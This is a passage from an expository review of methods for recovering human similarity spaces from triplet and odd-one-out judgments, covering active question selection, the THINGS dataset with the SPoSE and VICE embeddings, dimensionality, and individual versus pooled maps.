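| | Peach or tomato? | Tennis ball or candle? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the first answer if the plum is at (0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
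| Chance of the first answer if the plum is at (4, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the first answer overall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty left after the answer | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

If the person says "peach", the probability that the plum is at (0, 0) rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The answer about the tennis ball and the candle does not change this probability, because the plum is equally far from both wherever it is. A simpler method, which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict, would rate the two questions equally, because each possible answer to either question has a predicted chance of exactly 50%.

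The result depends heavily on the rule for how people answer. Tamuz and colleagues give the example of finding out whether a person's hair has length x or x + 1. If the two lengths are 10 cm and 11 cm, and both are equally likely, one possible question compares the person with someone bald and someone with 21 cm of hair. Another compares the person with people whose hair is 10 cm and 11 cm long.

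| Compare with | Gain under the logistic link | Gain under the crowd kernel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm and 21 cm | 1.00 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 10 cm and 11 cm | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |

The logistic link depends on the difference between squared distances. Suppose people are asked whether 10 cm hair is more like 0 cm hair or 21 cm hair. The squared distances are 100 and 121, and the difference of 21 makes the answer look almost certain. Most people would hesitate, because 10 cm is about equally far from both extremes. The crowd kernel's rule depends on the ratio of the squared distances, which is close to 1 here. Tamuz and colleagues found that a logistic model fitted their data well but picked poor questions, so a link function that is good enough for answers to random questions can still work badly for choosing which questions to ask.

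"Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel" tested its method with online workers on 225 pictures of neckties, floor tiles and flags. To score a map, a computer picked a secret target picture, asked 20 questions about it and ranked all the pictures by how likely each was to be the target. Maps made from 22 answers per picture, 10 to random questions and 12 to chosen ones, did as well as maps made from 35 answers per picture to random questions. That is 4,950 answers instead of 7,875, a saving of 37%. The saving was measured at one level of performance, and the paper expected little benefit with very few answers or very many.

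### Larger questions

*Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (Canal, Fenu and Rozell, 2019) extended the idea to questions that ask a person to rank several items by similarity to an anchor. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so one answer can supply up to 4.6 bits, compared with at most one bit from a triplet judgment.

To calculate the information gain, the InfoTuple method starts with the uncertainty about the answer, rather than about the map, and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the map were known. For the peach and the tomato, this gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, as before. For the tennis ball and the candle, it gives 1 − 1 = 0. The first term excludes questions with predictable answers, and the second excludes questions that a person could answer only by guessing. This version is also much faster to compute for rankings, because it doesn't require calculating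 the map's uncertainty separately for each of the 24 possible answers. It also counts what an answer reveals about all the items in the question, whereas the crowd kernel counts only what the answer reveals about the anchor.

Canal and colleagues compared chosen and random questions in an experiment with 3,000 pictures of food, over 7,000 online workers and 192,000 questions. Workers compared either two or four pictures with an anchor. The researchers tested how well each map predicted 1,200 separate triplet answers, given the total time workers had spent. Chosen questions did better than random ones, and chosen rankings of four did better than chosen triplets. Using larger questions didn't explain the gain by itself, because in simulations random rankings of four were no better than random triplets after allowing for the number of comparisons in each.

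People took only modestly longer to rank more items, up to six plus an anchor, but much longer beyond that. Rankings of four items also agreed better with the fitted map than triplet answers did. Canal and colleagues suggest that the additional items show people which property matters. That would make the answers more consistent, but larger questions might then measure a slightly different similarity space.

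A simpler way to collect several comparisons at once is to change the screen and still choose the items shown at random. In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, by Wilber, Kwak and Belongie, workers see an anchor and a grid of other items, and click on the ones most like the anchor. Every item they pick counts as closer to the anchor than every item they leave. Picking 8 items out of 16 yields 8 × 8 = 64 triplets, the most possible for a grid of that size.

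Those 64 triplets carry much less information than 64 separate answers. There are 12,870 ways to pick 8 items from 16, so one screen supplies at most 13.7 bits, or 0.21 bits per triplet. DTU's *Slagelse summer school lecture 2* (2016) reports that, in practice, individual grid triplets seem to do worse than triplets collected separately, but there are so many of them that the maps improve anyway. It advises using the largest grid that workers are comfortable with at the price offered and having them select about half of the items.

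The fairest way to compare kinds of question is probably by how much of the person's time they take. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people took to answer several kinds of question about whether words are positive or negative. It then used existing human ratings to simulate how many questions of each kind a computer would need to learn the distinction with 75% accuracy. The last column multiplies the time per question by the number of questions.

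| Question | Seconds each | Number needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose questions to gain the most information per second, the total time fell by more than 57% compared with labels alone. That percentage may not carry over to triplets, because learning one boundary between two kinds of word is much easier than recovering a map, but counting questions will surely still give different results from counting minutes.

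### Comparing everything with a few landmarks

Another option is to fix a few items as landmarks and ask only questions that involve them. This is more deliberate than sampling from all the questions, but it is not strictly active selection, because the researcher can choose the landmarks before collecting any answers.

*Landmark Ordinal Embedding* places items in d dimensions by using d + 3 randomly chosen items as landmarks. For 32 items in five dimensions, that means eight landmarks and 3,720 possible questions. The answers about each landmark give its squared distances to all the other items, except for an unknown constant. The eigenvalue formula of Jain and colleagues supplies the missing constants, and there are d + 3 landmarks because the formula needs more than d + 2 items. A computer can then calculate each item's position from its distances to the landmarks.

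The landmark method takes less computing time than standard methods but needs more answers. With 100,000 simulated items in two dimensions, standard methods took about six times as long to reach a similar accuracy.

A compromise is to use the landmark map only as the starting point for a standard fit. In one simulation, 30% of the answers went into the landmark map, and the standard fit couldn't reuse them because it assumes that questions are drawn evenly from all the possible ones. At that rate, a study that needed 10,000 random answers for the final fit would have to collect about 14,300 in total. That may be worthwhile for a huge online catalogue, where answers are plentiful and computing is slow. In a test on a small collection of food pictures, starting from the landmark map reduced the fitting time from 9.9 to 8.0 seconds, which is too little to justify thousands of extra questions.

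Jamieson and Nowak also tried using landmarks to get every comparison right. They ranked all the other items by similarity to each landmark, and ranked the landmarks by similarity to each of those items. This took nearly as many questions as sorting alone, even though they stopped each simulation as soon as the map was correct, a point a real researcher couldn't recognize.

### Two live tests with different results

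*NEXT* (Jamieson, Jain and colleagues, 2015) presented a system for running active selection with online workers. One of its first tests compared actively chosen triplet questions with random ones and found "no evidence for gains from adaptive sampling," as quoted by Sievert and colleagues. In 2023, Sievert and colleagues released a similar system, Salmon, and reported that random sampling needed two to three times as many answers as Salmon did.

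The older system did produce gains in another experiment, in which workers judged which of two captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon was funnier and the goal was to find the funniest of 25. The two best selection methods halved the uncertainty about the top captions, which Jamieson and colleagues equate to needing a quarter as many answers. But finding a winner is easier for active selection, because the researcher can stop asking about captions that are clearly not funny, and updating a caption's score takes almost no computing. A similarity map must include every item, and updating it is slow.

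That slowness is a serious problem online. People notice delays of more than about 400 milliseconds, and sending data takes 100 to 200 milliseconds each way. This leaves 50 to 100 milliseconds to process an answer, update the map and choose the next question, according to Jamieson and colleagues. The crowd kernel's search alone took seconds per item in 2011. The system can save time by searching less carefully or updating the map less often, but either makes the questions worse.

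Choosing questions well is harder when many people answer at once. If 50 workers each answer a question every four seconds, 125 answers arrive during a ten-second update of the map. The system has to choose all of those questions using the old map, so many may yield the same information. Jamieson and Davis warn in *Active Learning in the Era of Big Data* that such delays can reduce the advantage of chosen questions over random ones.

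One part of Salmon shows questions and collects answers, while another updates the map and searches for good questions in the background. Sievert and colleagues also had to change the search. They credit the gains to these changes, but they only summarize their experiments and don't show how much each change contributed. Using the wrong rule for how people answer could also have hidden the benefit in the earlier test, as the hair example suggests.

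Delays are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the gain can be small even without them. Heim, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information*, asked three online workers each of the 296,310 possible anchored questions about 85 pictures of shoes. They could then simulate any selection method by looking up the majority answer to each question it chose. The simulations had no delays, and the majority vote removed some of the noise. Even so, active selection beat random questions by much less than it had on a set of food pictures. Heim and colleagues suspect that the remaining noise was the reason, although all three workers had agreed on 82% of the questions.

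### Using what is already known about the items

Heim and colleagues got a more dependable improvement by giving the computer a description of each item. In their method, some of an item's coordinates are known features multiplied by weights, and the rest are free. The answers determine the weights first, and the free coordinates then account for what the features don't. Because all items share the same weights, an answer about one pair of shoes helps place every other pair.

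For the shoes, the features came from an image-recognition network and were reduced to three numbers per picture. Using the network's full features alone gave an error rate of 39% on the triplets. Most of the fitted maps, with or without features, had a lower error rate than that after 170 answers, which is two rounds of one question per item. From then on, maps with features generally had lower error than maps without them, whether the questions were chosen or random.

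Features can help even when they predict the triplets poorly. For 73 pictures of food, ratings of six tastes had an error of 46%, barely better than guessing, but the maps made with them were again better than those made without features. The method gave a large weight to sweetness and often none to sourness or spiciness.

The features also helped with a common problem at the start of active selection, when the early maps are too poor to show which questions are informative. In a simulation with 250 items, both active methods did worse than random questions for the first few rounds, but the method with features recovered by the fourth round. With the shoes, only the crowd kernel had this problem.

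### Why the proven gain is so much larger

In theory, active selection should reduce the number of questions by far more than a factor of two or three. If Jamieson and Nowak are right, the number needed for n items in d dimensions grows as dn log n instead of n³. For 32 items in five dimensions, that could be as much as a twentyfold reduction, from nearly all of the 14,880 possible questions to a minimum of 714. The reduction would be much larger with more items.

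Those figures are for predicting every comparison correctly, whereas the experiments measured how well a map predicts most answers. A simple case shows how much the goal matters. Suppose a researcher wants to place one more item on a line where the positions of all the others are known. Each question compares two known items and reveals on which side of their halfway point the new item lies. If the halfway points are spread evenly and the person never errs, m random questions leave an average of 2/(m + 2) of all the questions undecided. Choosing each question so that its halfway point is in the middle of the remaining range halves the undecided share each time.

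| Share of questions left undecided | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 4 |
| 1% | 198 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 10 |

Choosing the questions reduces the number needed by a factor of less than five if 10% error is acceptable, but by a factor of 200 if the researcher wants 0.1%. Random questions quickly cover the easy comparisons, but after that the map already implies most of the answers. Choosing the questions avoids this repetition by focusing on comparisons that the map doesn't yet resolve.

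When the goal is to predict ordinary human answers, choosing the questions should reduce their number by a factor of about two or three, which is near the top of the table. The last questions left to ask are near ties, which people answer more or less at random. If a person guesses whenever the new item is within 5% of the line's length from a halfway point, halving stops working after three or four questions, when the remaining range is about as wide as the region in which they guess.

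### How chosen questions distort the data

Active selection tends to pick the questions that people answer least reliably. A question is worth asking only if its answer is uncertain, and it is often uncertain because the two distances are nearly equal. Selecting by information gain is meant to exclude these near ties, but it can do so only if the map and the link function are roughly right. Otherwise, it may keep choosing near ties and do worse than random sampling.

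Choosing the questions also makes accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose half of all questions are clear and half are near ties, and a person answers 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the near ties correctly. A perfect map would predict 75% of the answers to random questions. If 80% of the chosen questions are near ties, the same map would predict only 63% of the answers to those. A researcher who tested the map on chosen questions would think it much worse than it is.

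The test questions must therefore be a random sample, collected separately, which reduces the gain from active selection. If active selection cuts the answers needed for fitting from 10,000 to 4,000, but the test still takes 1,000 random answers, the total falls from 11,000 to 5,000, a 2.2-fold reduction instead of 2.5-fold. Checks for careless workers add more questions. Tamuz and colleagues devoted 20% of each task to questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

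Answers to chosen questions are also harder to reuse. The guarantees for prediction require the fitting answers and the new ones to come from the same source, which they no longer do. Questions chosen to place items on a two-dimensional map may also leave out the comparisons that would reveal a third dimension. Jamieson and colleagues point out that publishing the answers isn't enough to let others repeat the experiment, because the questions depended on the software and the order in which answers arrived. A researcher who isn't yet sure of the number of dimensions or the link function has good reason to keep a substantial share of random questions in the fitting data too.

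## What pooled answers from thousands of people have recovered

In the largest attempt to recover a similarity space from triplets, researchers asked thousands of online workers odd-one-out questions about the 1,854 THINGS objects. They drew the questions nearly at random, with no active selection, and fitted one embedding to everyone's answers together. Zheng and colleagues started with about 1.45 million answers. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, increased the total to 4.70 million.

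The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw three unlabeled photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. Nobody told them what should make an object odd. Each block of 20 questions paid 10 cents, and people could do as many blocks as they liked. A typical answer took 2.8 seconds.

In all, 14,025 workers gave 5.5 million answers, which would cost about $28,000 at that rate. Hebart and colleagues discarded the 15% of answers that came from workers who responded too fast or too repetitively, or who reported more than three different ages. The rest came from 12,340 people, who averaged about 380 answers each.

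### Covering every pair

There were too many sets of three objects to ask about them all, so Hebart and colleagues chose questions that would cover all 1,717,731 pairs about equally often. Each question covers three pairs. Excluding questions repeated on purpose, each pair appeared 7.99 times on average. Every pair appeared at least once, and 98.5% appeared at least six times. Choosing questions purely at random would have missed nearly 600 pairs and shown 19% of all pairs fewer than six times.

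Eight appearances are too few to measure a pair's similarity well on their own. If people in general keep two objects together a third of the time, the share in a sample of eight answers is typically off by 17 percentage points. The embedding makes up for this by also using answers about other pairs, fitting each object's coordinates to all of the roughly 7,400 answers in which it appears.

### Measuring how much people agree

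To find the noise ceiling, the researchers collected many answers to each of 1,000 triplets and kept these answers out of the fitting. If 50% of people pick the same object in one triplet and 80% do in another, the ceiling for the two is the average, 65%.

Hebart and colleagues report ceilings between 67.7% and 68.9% for three such sets, with 25 or 40 answers planned per triplet. These are overestimates, though less so than the ceiling for the wood samples. If everyone guessed, the method would give a ceiling of about 41% with 40 answers per triplet, when the correct value would be 33%.

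In a fourth set, the same person saw each triplet twice. People were 86.3% consistent with themselves, much more than they were with each other. This figure is probably too high as well, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 questions later and people may have remembered their first answer.

### The SPoSE model

Zheng and colleagues called their model SPoSE, for Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding. It is the odd-one-out model introduced above, with coordinates that are never negative and mostly close to zero. The formula that turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities is a *softmax*.

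In one of their examples, people might pair a tomato with a carton of milk when the third object is a table, but not when it is wine. Made-up coordinates on four dimensions show how the model accounts for this.

| | Food | Drink | Red | Wooden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. Neither has anything in common with the table, so the other two similarities are 0. The probability that a person pairs the tomato with the milk is

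e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0 + e^0) = 4.48 / 6.48 = 0.69.

With wine as the third object, no coordinate changes, so the tomato and the milk still have a similarity of 1.5. The similarity is 1 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.75 for the milk and the wine, and 1.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.25 for the tomato and the wine. Raising e to these three similarities gives 4.48, 15.64 and 3.49. The probability of pairing the tomato with the milk falls to 0.19, and the tomato becomes the most likely odd one out, with a probability of 0.66.

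Hebart and colleagues started each object with 90 random coordinates between 0 and 1, then adjusted the coordinates to fit the answers, with the usual penalty on their total. They then dropped every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. Different random starts gave slightly different results, so they ran the procedure 72 times and kept the embedding whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the other runs.

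The smaller collection gave 49 dimensions and the larger one 66. Only some of these dimensions apply to each object. In the 49-dimensional embedding, the median object had 14 coordinates above zero. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) reports that six to eleven dimensions per object were enough for 95% to 99% of the model's performance.

### How well the embedding predicts people

Hebart and colleagues report that the 49-dimensional embedding predicted 64.6% of answers on the repeated triplets and the 66-dimensional one predicted 64.1%. Both accuracies are nearly nine tenths of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling. Tripling the number of answers therefore did not improve overall accuracy.

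The larger collection did help with finer distinctions. Hebart and colleagues compared both embeddings with eight existing sets of similarity ratings within a category, such as animals or vehicles. The embedding from the larger collection predicted seven of the eight better, with an average gain of 0.04 in the correlation. Random triplets provide little information about distinctions within a category. If a category contains 5% of the objects, only about one triplet in 8,000 falls entirely within it. Such a category has some 130,000 possible triplets, but the first collection would contain only about 180 answers about them and the second about 575.

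In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues picked 48 objects, each from a different common category, and collected 43,200 answers covering all 17,296 possible triplet questions about them. They then refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two or more of the 48, so the model's estimates of how similar these objects were to each other came only from comparisons with other objects.

The model predicted 59.2% of the answers. The lower score is understandable, because no two of the objects shared a category and there was rarely an obvious pair. The model was much better at predicting averages. For each pair, Zheng and colleagues calculated the share of answers that kept the two objects together, across all possible third objects. The predicted and observed shares correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.39 for the best of four sets of coordinates derived mainly from text. Each observed share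 was based on about 115 answers, which averages out much of the inconsistency in single answers.

A sparse sample was enough to predict average similarities for pairs not included in the fit, which is strong evidence that such a sample can recover a pooled similarity space.

### Getting by with fewer answers

SPoSE gives a single number for each coordinate, whether hundreds of answers support it or only a few. VICE, the method of Muttenthaler and colleagues, gives each coordinate a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. At each step of the fit, VICE draws a random value from every curve, replaces negative values with zero, and checks how well the result explains the answers. The curve stays wide for a coordinate that the answers hardly constrain.

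VICE also replaces SPoSE's penalty, which amounts to assuming that larger values become steadily rarer. VICE instead assumes that values follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. This is closer to how the fitted coordinates look, so VICE needs fewer answers to overcome errors in its assumption.

VICE uses the widths of the curves to drop dimensions. An object counts towards a dimension if its coordinate has at least a 95% probability of being above zero. A coordinate with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 passes, at 99%, but one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 fails, at 84%. After correcting for the number of objects tested, VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects count towards it. The fit stops once the number of dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data.

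With the whole first collection, the new method, VICE, predicted 63.8% of the answers, barely more than SPoSE's 63.7%. Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted both methods to parts of the training data of about 1.3 million answers.

- With 5% of it, or about 65,000 answers, SPoSE was only slightly better than guessing. VICE was much better than guessing and varied little between random starts and between different parts of the data.
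- With 10%, or about 130,000 answers, SPoSE's results still varied widely. VICE's remained stable, and it was significantly more accurate.

This is the best direct evidence of how few answers a pooled embedding needs. With 65,000 answers, roughly nine out of ten pairs of objects never appear in the same triplet. A 49-dimensional embedding has about 91,000 coordinates, which is more than the number of answers, so the fit can work only because most coordinates are near zero. If 14 coordinates per object matter, the method has to estimate about 26,000, but it must also identify which ones they are.

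Predicting much better than chance is still a modest standard. SPoSE was close to its best accuracy by the end of the first collection, so near-ceiling prediction takes at most about 1.3 million answers. The VICE results show that a rougher but stable embedding takes far fewer, perhaps a twentieth as many.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a guarantee, and it is much less pessimistic than the one for distance maps. They assume that rounding every coordinate to one of a few values, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, costs little accuracy. For n items in d dimensions, there are then 5^(nd) possible embeddings. For any one of them, the chance that m random answers make its error rate look better than it is by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²). Multiplying this by the number of embeddings limits the chance that any of them looks so misleadingly good. To keep that chance below one in a thousand,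 it is enough to have

m = (nd × ln 5 + ln 1000) / (2ε²).

For 32 items in five dimensions and an ε of ten percentage points, the new formula gives about 13,200 answers. Jain and colleagues' bound gave 64 million, though for a different model and measure of error. For the THINGS objects in 49 dimensions, the new formula gives 7.3 million, at least five times as many as SPoSE needed to get near the ceiling.

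### Comparing the totals with dn ln n

For 1,854 objects, dn ln n is about 684,000 with 49 dimensions and 921,000 with 66. Two other large collections allow the same comparison: the unpublished set of adjectives that Muttenthaler and colleagues analysed, and the photographs in *Core dimensions of human material perception*.

| Collection | Items | Answers | Dimensions found | dn ln n | Answers divided by dn ln n |
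|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, first collection | 1,854 | 1.45 million | 49 | 684,000 | 2.1 |
| THINGS, full collection | 1,854 | 4.70 million | 66 | 921,000 | 5.1 |
| Adjectives | 2,372 | 0.8 million | 21 | 387,000 | 2.1 |
| Materials | 600 | 1.8 million | 36 | 138,000 | 13 |

The last column shows what researchers collected, which may be more than they needed. The first row is the most useful because tripling the number of answers afterwards didn't raise overall accuracy, so about twice dn ln n was enough to predict answers to random questions with near-ceiling accuracy. For the molecule map of Sievert and colleagues, the factor was about 25.

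Several differences could explain that gap. SPoSE assumes that most objects score near zero on each dimension, which a distance map doesn't, and an odd-one-out answer carries up to 1.58 bits instead of one. The standard of success differs too, since predicting answers to random THINGS questions mostly requires telling tools from animals. The formula also depends on d, the number of dimensions, which here is estimated from the same answers. The 65,000 answers that gave VICE a stable embedding are a tenth of dn ln n if d is 49, but about equal to it if d is five.

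### Do people have 66 dimensions?

The number of recovered dimensions rose from 49 to 66 as answers accumulated. The 17 extra dimensions were either there all along or produced by the method, since people presumably didn't start comparing objects in new ways during that time.

SPoSE's penalty favors merging similar dimensions when answers are scarce. Suppose a cactus and a lettuce both have a coordinate of 1 on "plant" and 1 on "green". Their similarity is 2, and the penalty applies to the sum of their coordinates, which is 4. A single "green plant" dimension with coordinates of √2 gives the same similarity but lowers the sum to 2.83. The merged dimension is wrong only for things that fit one description but not the other, such as green bottles and brown logs. Once there are enough answers about those, separate dimensions improve the fit by more than they increase the penalty. Hebart and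 colleagues found that "plant-related" and "green" were among the dimensions that split in the larger collection.

They had also predicted the new number of dimensions. Using up to 1.4 million answers, they recorded how the number grew with every additional 100,000 answers and fitted a curve that levels off. The curve predicted about 66.5 dimensions at 4.5 to 5 million answers and a final value of 67.5, with a 95% interval from 62 to 75. The prediction was very accurate, but it applies only to SPoSE, and other methods find different numbers of dimensions in the same answers.

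| Method | Answers | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, as refitted by Muttenthaler and colleagues | 1.45 million | 52 | 63.7% |
| VICE | 1.45 million | 44 | 63.8% |
| SPoSE | 4.70 million | 66 | 64.1% |
| SRF | 4.70 million | 35 | 64.0% |

SRF, the method in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, first reduces the answers to one number per pair of objects, based on how often people kept the two together. It then looks for the number of dimensions that best predicts pairs left out of the fit. During this search it fits only a sparse selection of pairs, because with more, the remaining pairs would follow almost automatically from the rest and the test would favour too many dimensions.

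With 35 dimensions, SRF also matched SPoSE's correlation of 0.90 on the 48 objects. SPoSE's 31 additional dimensions improved accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points. They may still matter for rare comparisons within a category, where the larger collection did better. But that gain could also come from more precise coordinates on the old dimensions. According to the SRF paper, surplus dimensions can fit noise and still appear coherent, so the additional dimensions could look meaningful without being needed.

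SPoSE and VICE disagree more about the number of dimensions when the collection is small. For 36 foods, SPoSE found 16 dimensions and VICE found 5, with accuracies of 69.8% and 69.3%. The number also depends on which objects are chosen. Studdiford and colleagues took 128 concepts from the published THINGS embedding and found that 30 uncorrelated dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance.

It seems safest to read 66 as the number of distinctions that 4.7 million answers can support under SPoSE's penalty. People may well make more, as Gauthaman and Bonner's power law suggests, but the rise from 49 to 66 is not evidence that they do, because it would have happened whether people have 66 dimensions or 600.

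### Whose similarity space it is

SPoSE treats all the answers as if they came from one inconsistent person. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't separate each person's inconsistency from the differences between people. Unless everyone shares one similarity space, the result describes the population and may not match any one person's space.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, half the population always pairs the tomato with the lipstick, because both are red, and the other half always pairs it with the rock, because both can be thrown. The pooled embedding will have dimensions for colour and throwing, and will give each pairing a probability of about one half. It describes a person who hesitates between two criteria, although nobody in this population does. Its accuracy on this question can't exceed 50%, while a separate embedding for each half could reach 100%.

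The repeated triplets suggest that people often differ from one another in their judgments. People gave the same answer on 86% of the repeats, but the best possible prediction from pooled answers is right only about 68% of the time. Memory of earlier answers explains part of that gap, though probably not all of it.

The pooled answers come from a particular group of people. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the workers were in the United States, and that a chef might group foods differently from other people. Workers who completed more blocks also had more influence on the embedding.

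None of this is a serious problem for predicting what an unknown member of that population will say. The pooled embedding did well on the 48 objects, and Riesenhuber reports that those answers came from new participants. Modeling a single person is harder, because someone who answers 380 random questions, the average in this collection, never sees about 1,000 of the 1,854 objects. Those answers would be enough to measure how well the pooled embedding predicts that person, give or take two or three percentage points, but far too few to fit a separate embedding for that person.

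## How many answers one person's space needs

A personal map is more realistic for a few dozen items than for the 1,854 THINGS objects, and there is much less to estimate if part of the map can come from other people's answers. For 32 items in five dimensions, a researcher could estimate any of these for one person:

- **A separate map.** It has 160 coordinates. Shifting the map accounts for 5 of these numbers, rotating it for 10 and rescaling it for 1, and none of these changes affects a comparison. That leaves 144 unknowns.
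- **A personal metric on a shared map.** Everyone has the same map, but each person can stretch it in any direction. A symmetric 5 × 5 table describes the stretching, and it has 15 different entries.
- **Personal weights on shared dimensions.** Each person can stretch the map only along its own five axes, which takes 5 numbers.

The counts of 15 and 5 include the overall scale, which reflects how consistently the person answers. The count of 144 leaves it out.

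A standard approximation in statistics gives a rough idea of how many answers are needed per unknown. If a model with k unknowns has the right form, fitting it to m answers makes its average logistic loss on new answers about k/(2m) higher than the best possible. Suppose the best map would predict each answer with 75% confidence. Its average loss would then be 0.19 bits (0.13 nats) per answer lower than that of 50-50 predictions. To lose no more than a tenth of this advantage, k/(2m) can be at most 0.013 nats, so m must be at least about 38 times k.

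| Estimate | Unknowns | Answers per unknown in a session of 600 | Answers needed at 38 per unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate map | 144 | 4 | 5,500 |
| Personal metric | 15 | 40 | 570 |
| Personal weights | 5 | 120 | 190 |

The approximation works only when there are many answers per unknown. The figure of 38 also depends on the person. It falls to about 14 if the best map predicts their answers with 90% confidence, and rises to about 250 at 60%. Earlier figures fall within this range. Haghiri and colleagues collected about 20 answers per unknown from each person in their laboratory, and Sievert and colleagues suggest 10,000 answers for 50 molecules, or 104 per unknown.

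A person can answer about 600 questions in half an hour. That should be enough for weights, and just about enough for a metric, but not for a separate map. Even without errors, 600 answers could not settle every comparison among the 32 items, which would take at least 714.

### Separate maps from half an hour of answers

Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, fitted separate maps anyway. They generated 32 images each of faces, places and objects, varying five attributes with two values each. The faces, for example, varied in age (older or younger), race (Black or white), gender (man or woman), setting (city or countryside) and time of day (midday or evening). After exclusions, 41 people had judged the faces, 39 the places and 47 the objects.

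Each person answered 610 anchored questions in about 30 minutes, using any criteria they liked:

- 300 were random.
- 300 came from a pool of 1,000 questions that all participants shared, and some of these appeared more than once.
- 10 were attention checks, in which one option was identical to the anchor.

Excluding the checks and repeats, each person answered at most 500 different questions. Colón and Rogers used 80% of the answers to fit a five-dimensional map and 20% to test it, so they had about 400 answers per person to estimate 144 unknowns. They chose five dimensions because the images varied in five ways and five had given the lowest prediction error in a pilot study comparing two to six.

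In all three domains, people's own maps predicted their test answers significantly better than other people's maps did. Colón and Rogers also grouped people with similar maps, which gave three groups for faces and two each for places and objects. For faces and objects, maps from a person's own group predicted that person's answers better than maps from other groups. For places, the difference was not significant (p = 0.21).

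To find out what the groups had attended to, Colón and Rogers fitted one map to each group's answers and tried to predict each image's attributes from its coordinates. These are the results for faces, where guessing would score 50%:

| Attribute | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Gender | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Age | 99% | 53% | 70% |
| Location | 54% | 91% | 35% |
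| Time of day | 59% | 82% | 49% |

The 35% is probably just another sign that location was missing from group 3's map. Half of the faces were urban and half were rural, so if the four test images were mostly urban, the remaining 28 were mostly rural. A classifier with no other information then tends to predict "rural", which is wrong for most of the test images.

Two other studies also found that people's own maps best predicted their judgments. In *Yours and Ours*, 71 people each answered 1,012 triplet questions about the expressions of 36 faces. Their maps fell into four groups. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) fitted a three-dimensional map of 58 colours to each person's judgments. These maps also predicted judgments better than CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences.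 The maps fell into two groups, one with more distinct colour categories and one with a more continuous space.

### What beating other people's maps shows

If everyone had the same similarity space and differed only in their random errors, a person's own map would have no advantage in predicting their new answers. Such an advantage is therefore good evidence that people differ reliably. But a very crude map can have the same advantage, so it is not evidence that the coordinates are right.

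Suppose faces vary independently in gender and age. Ann judges similarity by gender and uses age only to break ties, while Ben does the opposite, and both guess if neither attribute helps. Now suppose their maps are fitted so poorly that Ann's contains only gender and Ben's only age.

| Map used to predict Ann's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ben's crude map | 62.5% |
| Ann's crude map | 75% |
| A complete map of Ann's space | 87.5% |

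Ann's map beats Ben's by 12.5 percentage points, although it lacks one of her two dimensions entirely.

Other people's maps are also easy to beat, since each is as noisy as the person's own, but the crowd's average is harder. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed a study in which people arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. For 150 of these people, Higashi predicted the distances using the person's own settings, the crowd's or another person's. The person's own settings gave a correlation of 0.352 with the actual distances, which was 0.050 higher than the crowd's (0.302) and 0.093 higher than another person's (0.259).

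Colón and Rogers averaged the accuracies of other people's maps instead of fitting one map to all their answers. Forty people would supply about 16,000 answers for such a map, and it isn't clear that a personal map based on 400 would be more accurate.

Their procedure also favours the person's own map. They kept the version with the lowest error on the person's test answers, so those answers helped choose the map. They then compared accuracies using an 80/20 split of each person's answers, but they don't say whether this was the same split. If it was a new one, most of the "held-out" answers had already been used in the fit. Setting aside a third group of answers would avoid both problems. With 100 test answers, chance alone typically shifts one person's accuracy by four or five percentage points, so the result describes people on average rather than any particular participant.

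A better test of recovery is to fit two maps to separate halves of a person's answers and see whether they agree. Higashi did something similar but described each person more simply, with just four numbers. Agreement between numbers from different trials in one session was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, but agreement between the original numbers and those from a later day was only 0.49.

I would be cautious about the groups as well.

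Colón and Rogers chose the number of groups with a score that measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. This score is undefined for a single group, so the method always finds at least two. Better prediction within groups doesn't prove that the groups are distinct either, because splitting a continuous range of people in half would also put similar people together. Higashi found such a range in 553 people's ratings of artworks, where the distribution of preferences for abstract or figurative art had a single peak.

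### One shared map with personal weights

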